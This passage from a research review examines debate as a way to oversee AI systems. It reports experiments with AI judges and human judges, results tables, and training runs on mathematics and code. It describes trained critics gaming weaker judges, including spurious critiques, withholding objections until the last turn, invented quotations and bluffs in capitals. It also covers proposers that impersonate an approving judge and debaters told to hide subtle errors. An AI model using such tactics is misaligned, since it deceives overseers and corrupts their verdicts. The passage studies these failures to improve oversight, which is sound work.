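| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
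| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of these eight rows as gains for debate over consultancy. The gains in plain accuracy were about 11 percentage points on the puzzles, 8 on code and 2.5 to 5 on mathematics.

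The mathematics results look weaker when compared with how the judges did when they saw only the answer. The gpt-oss judge did as well with the answer alone as it did after a debate. It did worse in consultancy because the proposer's defence persuaded it to accept wrong answers, so debate only undid that damage. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, did worse after a mathematics debate than with no argument at all. Debate clearly improved on the judge's unaided performance in only four of the eight rows.

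In the two puzzle pairings and the larger Qwen pairing on code, most of debate's benefit over consultancy came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. With the Gemini models, the judge accepted a wrong answer on 18.3% of the puzzles in consultancy and on 8.3% in debate. Judges didn't reject more right answers in any of the three pairings, which they would have been expected to do if critics had been winning by entangling honest proposers.

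The larger Qwen judge's gain from debate on code depended partly on its instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions, the judge did better in consultancy, and debate's lead fell from 0.14 points to about 0.07. They treat the smaller figure as more reliable.

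### A critic who knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

To test the first condition, they checked whether the critic's decisions to agree or disagree with an answer were better than the judge's verdicts when it saw only the answer. In the three pairings on puzzles and code where debate helped, the critic was clearly better, and the judge scored within about 0.03 of the critic after reading its message. In the other two code pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had nothing to gain from its message.

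A critic can have this advantage even if the judge is bad at solving the problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, but debate helped it a great deal. The smaller gpt-oss model solved 59% of the code problems, and debate didn't help it. Elasky and colleagues write that a judge must be above a capability threshold, by which they mainly mean that it must be able to check an argument. They say this threshold varies with the subject.

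They tested the second condition by having Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. On code, the gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of these verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate. The smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. The three judges that benefited had rates of about 90% or higher in both formats. Hearing both sides therefore seems to have made the weaker judges less careful, because they could report what each side said and pick one.

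Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings on code and puzzles. It passed one further test. A judge who is nearly as good as the critic has less to learn from the critic, and when they replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model and reused the same debates, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 while the debate score barely changed.

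Debate doesn't help only by giving the judge more arguments. On code, Elasky and colleagues tried two consultants who each wrote and defended an answer without seeing the other's work. This made no clear difference with the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's score. On QuALITY, two independent cases had been almost as useful as a debate because they gave the judge evidence it couldn't otherwise see. On code, the judge already had all the information, so it needed a critic to check the answer.

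The later account is less reassuring about the judges. Elasky and colleagues found that the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. But they think the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, despite instructions to check for itself.

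That is hard to reconcile with their earlier finding that the same judge had checked almost all of its correct verdicts on code. One possible explanation is that the judge ran the checks the critic suggested. The earlier figures also come from a single AI reviewer whose labels no person had verified. If the judge mostly follows the critic, how well debate works depends on the critic's honesty, and these critics had little reason to be dishonest.

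### Wrong verdicts with the evidence in view

Judges in these experiments reached many of their wrong verdicts despite having the evidence they needed. In one code debate, the proposer's program printed 4 when the input was zero, but the correct output was 1. The critic said that the program failed on zero, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence, saying it had a special rule for zero, but the program had no such rule.

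Elasky and colleagues sorted the errors by type. When judges accepted a wrong answer on the puzzles, at least 89% of the time they had adopted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against it instead of against the examples. On code, the gpt-oss judge and the smallest Qwen judge took a shortcut in at least 92% of the cases where they accepted a wrong answer, most often by repeating a debater's claims as if they had verified them.

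Adopting the proposer's rule is closer to entanglement than the shortcut is, because the proposer has set the terms on which everyone else argues. Critics who endorsed a wrong answer had usually also accepted the proposer's framing of the problem. Nobody had designed these arguments to trap a critic, so a critic can adopt a mistaken framing without being deliberately tricked.

Wrongful rejections looked different. In a debate about a tournament problem, the proposer's program was correct, but the critic traced it by hand, left out the step that reduces a counter at the end of each round of the trace, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer answered the objection properly by pointing out the omission, but the critic repeated its faulty trace. A judge could only know that the proposer was right by redoing the calculation. Otherwise, it would see two confident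 accounts of the same code.

Spurious critiques like this one were rare on the puzzles, where critics objected to a correct answer in fewer than 2% of debates. On code, the rate ranged from 3% to 10.7%. The highest rate came from the weakest pairing, in which the critic attacked about one in six correct answers. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between puzzles and code to how easily a false objection can be made to look plausible. A false rule for a puzzle has to fit several example grids that the judge can see, whereas a false trace through a program looks convincing to anyone who doesn't run it. The example grids thus help the judge check claims, as verified quotations do in the reading experiments. Training may make the problem worse, since Kenton and colleagues found that a critic rewarded for winning before a weakened judge routinely made up quotations.

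Judges can also introduce errors themselves. In another code debate, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked. The judge claimed that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above prevented that. The judge had instructions to construct its own counterexample, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that this encouraged it to invent one.

Some apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, the same team found that judges wrongly accepted answers 90% of the time after debates, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. But many of the tests turned out to be faulty. One task was to produce a series covering every day in a range, including both end dates. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test's expected answer was nine. Both debaters wrote programs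 that gave ten, and the judge's decision to accept them was counted as an error. An automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the tasks, and the team left the benchmark out of its main results.

### Claims on which people already had opinions

The judges in the code experiments were all AI models. Rahman and colleagues used human judges and chose a subject on which many of them had strong views. They took 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people who broadly accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

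Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, in which two copies of GPT-4o defended opposite answers. It fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies, in which one copy defended an answer that was correct in half of the consultancies. In both formats, each judge first said whether a claim was true, then read three rounds of argument, asking questions along the way, and answered again.

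Debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for judges with mainstream views, who were 71.1% accurate after debate and about 56% accurate after consultancy. Sceptics were 69.0% accurate after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

For the mainstream judges, debate helped mainly by stopping them from abandoning correct beliefs. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, which have no opponent. Judging from the remaining figures, they switched from wrong to right in about 15% of sessions in both formats. Debate still misled roughly one of these judges for every two it corrected.

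The debate judges were a better group with more practice, which weakens the comparison with consultancy. Everyone did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges weren't much more accurate before the arguments began, which suggests that they didn't know more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing what they read. The rise in accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% within the debates doesn't depend on this comparison, but it is modest and leaves judges well short of the 90% that OpenAI's team aimed for in 2019.

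This experiment also had a weaker safeguard than verified quotations from a single story. The models could cite material from a prepared collection that contained both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges couldn't open any of it. A debater defending a false claim could cite a real web page that supported it, and even if the honest debater cited a better source, the judge had only the debaters' word for how reliable each source was.

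Rahman and colleagues had two AI models label the debaters' tactics. In about two thirds of the debates, both models found that the debaters relied on conflicting evidence. Appeals to emotion were rare. Debaters on the wrong side appealed to critical thinking more often than those on the right side, which might be a way of raising doubt without refuting anything. But the labels only describe how the debaters argued, so they can't show how many of the judges' wrong verdicts came from a confusing exchange or a poor reply by the honest side.

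Without an assigned role, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, almost the same as human judges on the same claims. It was right 78.5% of the time when it played a person with a given background and beliefs, and the debaters knew those details.

### Has greater skill helped the correct side more?

Debate is supposed to become more reliable as debaters improve, because they should get better at exposing lies. The reading experiments give this some support. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges reached the right answer more often with skilled human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters, but less often with skilled human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants. When GPT-4 filled both roles, debate had no advantage over consultancy. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through the project. In the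 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, debate's advantage also grew with the debaters' ability, though Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend unclear for models at the level of GPT-4.

Arnesen and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to debate. They had it debate copies of itself and rewarded arguments that made the judge more confident in its side. By the end, it won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this training. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The same model argued both sides, so the training helped the correct side slightly more than the wrong one. A consultant trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but judges became no more accurate.

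The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training, while the trained consultant quoted 70% fewer. The debater's skills also carried over to a judge it had not trained against, which suggests that it hadn't just learned one judge's weaknesses. Quoting more should favour the truth, since the story contains better evidence for the right answer. But quoting has no direct equivalent in a dispute over a proof or a program.

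The evidence is much thinner where the debaters have to reason instead of quote. According to Arnesen and colleagues, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found a similar pattern on reading questions but could not reproduce it on other tasks. Elasky and colleagues compared several pairs of finished models, but they changed the judge along with the debaters, so their results don't isolate the effect of debating skill. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o on both sides of every debate, so they could not compare weaker debaters with stronger ones.

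These experiments also didn't count how often an honest debater knew its opponent was wrong but couldn't find the error. Elasky and colleagues say that the theory of obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their format. Arnesen and colleagues say that stronger models may learn to make such arguments. A 4-point rise in accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter debater can't rule that out, especially since both debaters could look up the answer in the story.

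## What do AI critics learn when they are trained to win?

The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could agree with a correct answer and still win, so they had little reason to invent faults. In the summer of 2026, two teams published experiments in which critics couldn't win by agreeing. They trained a proposer to solve mathematics problems and a critic to make an AI judge reject the solutions, and the critic's reward rose whenever the proposer's fell. In both experiments the proposer's answers improved, but the critic also learned to make objections that had little to do with whether an answer was right.

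Both teams chose mathematics so they could check the proposer's answers and the judge's verdicts against known answers, which they did not use to reward the debaters.

### Harsh critiques of correct answers

Wells and colleagues published their results in a July progress report. They used the harder problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. Qwen3-30B was both proposer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The proposer chose its own answer, so it didn't have to defend a wrong one.

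They tried two forms of debate. In the short form, the proposer gives a solution and the critic responds once. In the long form, the proposer can then reply, and the critic speaks once more. For comparison, they trained one proposer against the judge with no critic, which is a form of consultancy, and another directly on the true answers. They expected consultancy to work worst and training on the true answers to work best.

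With the Llama judge, accuracy on problems held back from training rose in all four runs, and both forms of debate finished between consultancy and the true answers. When the team used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the four runs were hard to tell apart. That judge could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could add little.

The judges' verdicts became less accurate even though the answers improved. In the long debates with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

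The team read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. In one critique, it wrote that the solution "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof", although MATH problems ask for an answer, not a proof. Wells and colleagues call such objections spurious critiques. This one doesn't identify a wrong step, so the judge has nothing to check and the proposer has nothing to correct. It would also fit almost any short solution, so the critic can use it without understanding the problem.

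### Agreeing first and attacking last

In the long debates, the critic also learned a trick the team calls a back-stab. It said in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, and waited until its last turn to declare the solution incorrect.

Suppose a proposer solves 3*x* + 5 = 20 and gets 5. The critic agrees, so the proposer has no objection to answer and uses its only reply to repeat that 5 is right. The critic then closes by calling the solution incorrect and incomplete because it never rules out other values of *x*. The proposer could answer this in one sentence, since subtracting 5 and dividing by 3 leaves only one possible value, but it has no turn left. The late objection entangles the proposer even though the mathematics is easy.

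Wells and colleagues blame two features of the rules. The critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution, with no reward for being honest. It also speaks last in both forms of debate. They therefore expect other models to learn similar behaviour on other tasks.

Wells and colleagues suggest two repairs. One is to have both sides make their final statements at the same time. This wouldn't stop the back-stab, because the critic could still save its objection for its final statement, and the proposer would have to write its own before seeing it. A rule against new objections at the end would deal with that more directly. The other is a large penalty for the critic if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. But someone has to decide whether the proposer has shown this, and the obvious candidate is the judge who believed the critique. They say they don't know whether such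 patches can make the game robust or whether subtler failures would replace the ones they fix.

They also warn against reading much into the rise in accuracy. The plotted results come from one random seed (one set of the chance choices made in training), although other runs pointed the same way. They were partly aiming for a positive result, and worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. They also left out some controls, such as a critic that doesn't learn, so they can't tell which part of the debate improved the answers. The evidence for spurious critiques is better, because these appeared with both judges and the team published transcripts that others can check.

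### A critic that kept the proposer in check

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a larger experiment in August. They thought Wells and colleagues had used problems that were too easy for their model, and had then weakened it by limiting how much it could reason. They chose harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students.

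The same model, about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, again served as both proposer and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed the same throughout. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the validation problems, which the team kept out of training. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the main experiment, the proposer gave a solution, the critic responded once, and the judge voted eight times. If six votes went to the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

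In runs without a critic, the proposer learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems. It wrote comments in which an imaginary judge or critic approved of its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one of these problems, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would still be waiting and would be typed first. Each of the other seven letters could be waiting or not, which gave 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, orders. The proposer added that the critic could find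 no flaws, though this debate had no critic, and the judge accepted 128. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 already, or the boss might deliver it at any point in the afternoon. Including those cases brings the total to 704. A critic could have pointed out the mistake in one sentence.

Peak accuracy on the validation problems was 72.6% for a proposer trained without a critic, 74.7% for one trained with a critic, and 77.3% for one trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

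Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after the peak than about these two points. Without a critic, accuracy fell as training went on, but with one it stayed close to its best level. This matters because people would use debate where they have no answer key, so they couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and when to stop training.

The comparison is based on only a few training runs: three without a critic, four with one, and one on the true answers. The team calculates a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

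Debate also trained the proposer more slowly. The team cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower training alone could delay reward hacking. But when the team matched players from different stages of training against each other, the critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the run and the proposer after about 40%. That looks more like training that had stabilized than the same decline happening more slowly.

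### Catches, nitpicks and bluffs

These results depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. With limits of up to 150 words, this didn't happen. They think debate training will probably produce debaters that hack the judge unless the designers restrict the players.

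With the limit in place, the critic sometimes found real errors, which is what debate is supposed to reward. One problem asks for the smallest product of two expressions whose sum is 8, where both expressions depend on the same three positive numbers. The further the expressions are from 4, the smaller the product. The proposer worked out that the first expression couldn't be less than about 3.62, and calculated the product at that value. The critic objected that no three positive numbers make the expression equal to 3.62, so the minimum can't occur there. The judge checked this with its own algebra and rejected the solution. The proposer's answer was about 15.86 and the true minimum is about 15.97, so the error would have been hard to spot from the answer alone.

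The critic also raised doubts about the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. These objections rarely won a majority of the votes, but the critic still got partial reward without one. If two of the eight votes went to the critic, its reward was 0.25 instead of 0. Averaging the votes makes the reward smoother, but it also rewards the critic for raising small doubts.

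Some objections were bluffs. In one debate, the proposer correctly found the two values of *x* that make three expressions a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one times a fixed number. The critic said the proposer had contradicted itself by using a formula where it didn't apply. But the proposer had dealt with that case separately, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

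Bluffing worked better on a judge that couldn't work through the algebra. The team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on invented quotations from the proposer's solution and false claims that the proposer had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. The judge had the solution and could have checked each quotation against it, but the critic still swayed it easily. The critic's valid points against this proposer were almost all about copying errors.

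The judge's instructions may have made honest criticism harder. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the reasoning. A critic can show that one step is wrong without showing that the answer is wrong, since a proposer can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which the critic was largely meant to make unnecessary.

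It may also be easier to learn how to exploit a judge than how to find errors. When Kenton and colleagues trained on true answers, the proposer's reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. With an AI judge, the difference was much smaller. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each question. If so, a critic that learns the judge penalizes incomplete proofs can use this on any question, while learning to find an error in algebra may not help it with geometry.

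### How answers can improve under unfair criticism

The proposer can still learn even if the judge rejects most correct answers, because learning depends on how often the judge accepts correct answers minus how often it accepts wrong ones.

In this kind of training, the proposer typically attempts the same problem several times; Wells and colleagues used eight attempts. The algorithm reinforces attempts that earn more than the average reward and discourages those that earn less. A critic that makes every attempt less likely to succeed also lowers the average, so the better attempts can still score above it.

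The following figures are invented, and assume that half the attempts are right. A reward of 1 means that the judge accepts the solution.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Average reward | Right answers compared with the average | What training reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | +15 points | 0.875 | +0.075 | Right answers |
| 20% | 5% | +15 points | 0.125 | +0.075 | Right answers |
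| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | Neither |
| 5% | 10% | −5 points | 0.075 | −0.025 | Wrong answers |

A judge who accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones is very unfair to the proposer, but teaches it as much as a lenient judge who accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Training would reinforce wrong answers, as in the last row, only if the critic were better at discrediting right answers than wrong ones.

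*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same result for models that learn from an unreliable grader. It calls the difference Youden's index, *J*, after a measure that statisticians use for diagnostic tests. When *J* is positive, training favours right answers, and when *J* is negative, learning runs backwards. In GRPO, a common training algorithm that also divides rewards by their spread, the average advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is

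*J* / *σ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. It deliberately added errors to the rewards for tasks scored by unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a program. When the grader rejected half the correct solutions and accepted 5% of the incorrect ones, the model's best score was 0.896, compared with 0.892 when both error rates were 5%. The lowest score, 0.781, came from a grader that was wrong half the time in both directions, for which *J* is zero. But most settings had only one run, and the errors were random, whereas training shifts a critic's errors toward those that work.

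The calculation explains why both a persuasive proposer and a persuasive critic can ruin training. A proposer that learns to impersonate the judge gets its wrong answers accepted almost as often as its right ones, perhaps 97% of the time compared with 98%. A critic that wins on almost every problem might reduce both figures to about 1%. In either case, right and wrong answers are accepted at nearly the same rate. The first case resembles Kenton and colleagues' training without a critic, and the second resembles their debates without a word limit. Despite the spurious critiques that Wells and colleagues saw, the difference between the two rates must have stayed large enough for the proposer to keep learning. It probably helped that a critic can point to real faults in a wrong solution as well as invented ones.

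A harsh critic can also slow learning without reversing it. If the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, there is about a one in three chance that it will reject all eight attempts at a problem. All the rewards are then zero, so the proposer learns nothing from that problem. With acceptance rates of 2% and 0.5%, the chance of eight rejections is about 90%. It helps to set the reward to the share of several votes that accept an attempt, because two rejected attempts can still get different rewards.

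Judge accuracy can be misleading here because it depends on how many of the answers are right. A judge who accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones gives the correct verdict 57.5% of the time when half the answers are right. If the proposer improves until 80% are right and the judge behaves as before, accuracy falls to 35%. So a fall in judge accuracy doesn't by itself show that a critic is hacking the judge. Wells and colleagues had better evidence because they also found that the judge rejected a growing share of correct solutions.

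An average over many problems can also hide the fact that training teaches errors on some of them. Suppose the difference is +15 points on 90 problems and −20 points on the other ten. The average is +11.5 points, but training still teaches errors on the ten. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports something similar for models trained on programming tasks with weak tests. Wrong programs didn't become more common overall, but close to half of the reward that the tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on certain predictable tasks.

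### Debaters told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested debaters that started out with instructions to deceive. They told the proposer to work out the correct answer privately and then present a wrong one, hiding a single subtle error in an otherwise careful solution. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to aim for the wrong verdict by attacking correct solutions and defending incorrect ones.

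Training raised the proposer's accuracy from very low to about the same peak as that of a proposer with normal instructions, both with and without a critic. By late in training, the proposer was ignoring the instruction and solving the problems. Debate still had the higher peak accuracy and the more reliable verdicts.

When both players were told to mislead the weakened judge, peak accuracy was again about the same as in a normal debate, but the verdicts were worse. The critic invented arithmetic errors and other flaws, and training didn't correct this.

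The difference between the two players makes sense given their rewards. A proposer usually earns less with a wrong answer than with a right one, so training should teach it to stop following its instruction. The critic was instructed both to defend wrong solutions and to attack correct ones. Training should discourage the defenses, which lower the critic's reward when they succeed, but not the attacks, which earn reward when the judge believes them. Once the critic stops defending wrong solutions, the judge accepts fewer of them, and the proposer can learn even though the critic still lies about correct ones.

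Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test, and leave it to others to test models that have learned to mislead through training. An instruction in a prompt is probably easier to override than behavior learned in training. The proposer was also bad at hiding its errors, and sometimes wrote things like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

In one early example without a critic, the problem was to find the smallest whole number for which the number itself and its square root through eighth root, each rounded down, are all different. The proposer showed that its method gave no solution in the cases it tried, then answered 1,024 anyway. At one point the judge concluded that 1,024 was the known answer to this competition problem. It rejected the answer only after recalculating the seventh and eighth roots and finding that both round down to 2. Errors this clumsy don't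 show whether a critic could find the single false step in a long argument, which was the difficulty with the physics debates of 2020.

### Does it matter if the critic lies?

In a post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues say that a critic that lies can still do its job. They plan to keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so they mostly don't mind what the critic says as long as it improves that answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. A proposer that must withstand such attacks should learn to give solutions that are correct and very convincing. Wells and colleagues mention a similar argument that dishonest critiques and worse verdicts may be acceptable to someone who cares only about the quality of the proposals.

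Yet in the same post, Kenton and colleagues say that judge hacking in the later turns is one of the main drawbacks of their method. They were disappointed to find the critic writing in capital letters and demanding that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw. They think the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it chooses its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack.

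These two views are compatible. A lie does no harm to the proposer if the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, but a critic that gets better at lying may remove that difference. Using a word limit to prevent this also restricts honest objections. A critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle flaw, and without that explanation the judge may accept a wrong answer. So even someone who doesn't care about the critic's honesty has reason to worry about judge hacking.

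The argument for tolerating lies also assumes that nobody will use the verdicts after training. Suppose the proposer gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, and the judge accepts 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge accepts 170 answers, of which 160 (94%) are right, and rejects 830, of which 640 (77%) are right. Since 80% of the answers were right before judging, a user learns almost nothing from a rejection, and discarding the rejected answers would throw away most of the right ones.

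Some proposals rely on verdicts or objections in this way. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 scheme, the user trusts an answer unless the second model points out a flaw. The scheme is useless if the second model always claims to have found one. Kenton and colleagues themselves suggest that developers who suspect a model of misbehaving could train it through debate and then sometimes run the full debate while the model is in use, to catch undesirable behaviour. A critic that objects to everything would be little help in catching it.

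Tolerating lies is also riskier when there is no answer key. In the mathematics experiments, the teams could check that answers were improving even as critics became less honest. Suppose an AI system is writing research plans, and during training the judge goes from accepting 60% of them to accepting 20%. The developers couldn't tell from that fall alone whether the critic had become better at finding faults or better at inventing them. They could add some problems with known answers to the training and test the judge on those, but a judge who can still recognise a correct sum under harsh criticism may not recognise a good research plan. Kenton and colleagues expect that plausible but unsound arguments may be much harder for a judge to detect on subjective questions than in mathematics.

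They suggest that future experiments on such questions could replace the answer key with a more powerful AI judge that is kept out of training. This would work for research on smaller models, but developers training their most capable model would have no stronger judge to use.

The critic's honesty also matters even if the developers discard everything the critic says. In both experiments, one model played both roles, so the model that learned to invent flaws as a critic would later answer users' questions. Kenton and colleagues use debate mainly to stop models from learning bad general habits when training rewards the wrong behaviour by mistake. Rewarding made-up quotations seems to carry the same risk. The model might learn to lie only when it plays the critic, or it might become more willing to lie in general. The team measured the accuracy of answers and verdicts, and left the effect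 on deception to future work. Training the critic as a separate model would avoid the problem, but would take twice as much memory.

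## How can an honest debater be led astray?

The critics in the mathematics experiments learned to attack correct solutions because the attacks earned reward. Training can make an honest debater dishonest in this way. An honest debater can also tell the truth and still lose, or believe a bad argument and give up a correct answer. Each problem needs its own remedy. A better scoring rule may help a truthful debater win, but it won't help one whose opponent has already convinced it of a wrong answer.

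A dishonest opponent can beat an honest debater by dodging questions or by making an argument with a flaw that nobody can locate. An honest debater can also lose by admitting how unsure it is, even if its opponent uses neither trick.

### The cost of admitting doubt

If the judge only picks a winner, a debater who says they are 99.99% sure a claim is true will usually beat an honest one who says 98%, even when 98% is the right figure. Over 100 such claims, the honest debater can expect to win only on the two or so that turn out to be false.

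Barnes and Christiano introduced scoring to prevent this, and it can be applied to the same 100 claims. It uses the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that a debater gave to the actual outcome. A debater who gave that outcome a probability of 1 scores 0, and any lower probability gives a negative score.

| Debater's probability | Score if the claim is true (98%) | Score if it is false (2%) | Average score |
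|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 98% | −0.0202 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| Dishonest: 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The averages are

0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 ≈ −0.098

0.98 × ln 0.9999 + 0.02 × ln 0.0001 ≈ −0.184.

The dishonest debater still scores about 0.02 higher on 98 out of 100 claims, a total gain of about 2 points, but it scores about 5.3 lower on each of the other two, a total loss of about 10.6. No other figure would give a better average score than 98%, so a debater does best on average by reporting what it believes. The game also stays zero-sum if each debater's reward is its own score minus its opponent's.

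Training may take a while to show this difference. There is about a 13% chance that all 100 claims are true, in which case the dishonest debater finishes ahead. A training run with many thousands of claims would correct for that.

In a debate, the score also depends on the judge finding out whether the claims are true, and a confident debater may persuade the judge to accept a false one. In this example, if the judge accepts every true claim, it must recognise at least 19% of the false ones for the honest debater to score higher. A judge that recognises fewer will reward the overstated figure, even with the logarithmic score.

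### False alarms before the real error

An honest critic can lose the judge's trust before it makes its best point. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at the research group Arcadia Alignment observed this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote solutions to programming problems, puzzles and formal proofs, as well as the critiques, and a weaker model judged them.

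The experiment needed 52,500 responses per question, so the team turned off the model's private reasoning to save money. The critic therefore had to look for errors in the same text the judge would read. It often announced a flaw, withdrew the claim, and did the same with a few more before finding a real error. By then, the team says, the judge was very suspicious. The team mentions this as a limitation of its set-up and did not measure how many debates it affected.

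A judge who can't check an objection has good reason to doubt it if the critic's earlier objections were false alarms. Suppose half of all critics are careful, and 90% of their objections are valid, while the other half are careless, and only 30% of theirs are. A judge who knows nothing else about a critic should give its first objection a 60% chance of being valid. If the first two objections turn out to be false alarms, the chance that the critic is careful falls to 2%, and the chance that its third objection is valid falls to about 31%.

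But this calculation leaves out that the critic withdrew its first two objections. A dishonest critic that makes one false objection and never withdraws it has no visible false alarms. A judge who counts withdrawn objections against a critic therefore gives critics a reason not to admit mistakes.

Private reasoning should solve much of this problem, because the critic can discard false alarms before it writes anything. The critics trained by Kenton and colleagues could reason privately, and their usual instructions were to name only the error that changed the final answer. Private reasoning doesn't help when the critic sincerely believes a false alarm. The proposer can then expose it, and the critic will have less credibility if it later finds a real error.

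### Giving up a correct answer

An honest debater can also change its mind for the worse. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments in which several language models discuss a question and then vote. Researchers often call this "multi-agent debate" too, but it has no judge and no reward for winning. It is also called multi-agent deliberation (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*).

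Each group had three models, in different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered a question, read the others' answers and reasoning, and then answered again, for two rounds. The majority answer was the group's answer. The questions covered common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics.

In 21 of the 30 combinations of group and subject, accuracy was lower after discussion than in a vote on the first answers, although many of the differences were small. In the worst case, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28% on general knowledge. Discussion helped some other groups. The accuracy of the group with one model of each kind rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same subject.

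Wynn and colleagues found that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two models agreed with it. Promising the models a payoff for each correct answer didn't significantly reduce the harmful changes and in many cases increased them.

Counting changed answers can exaggerate the harm, because a group that starts with mostly right answers has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. If 80 of 100 answers are right, and models abandon 10% of the right answers and correct 20% of the wrong ones, they lose eight right answers and gain four, even though they are twice as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to abandon a given right one.

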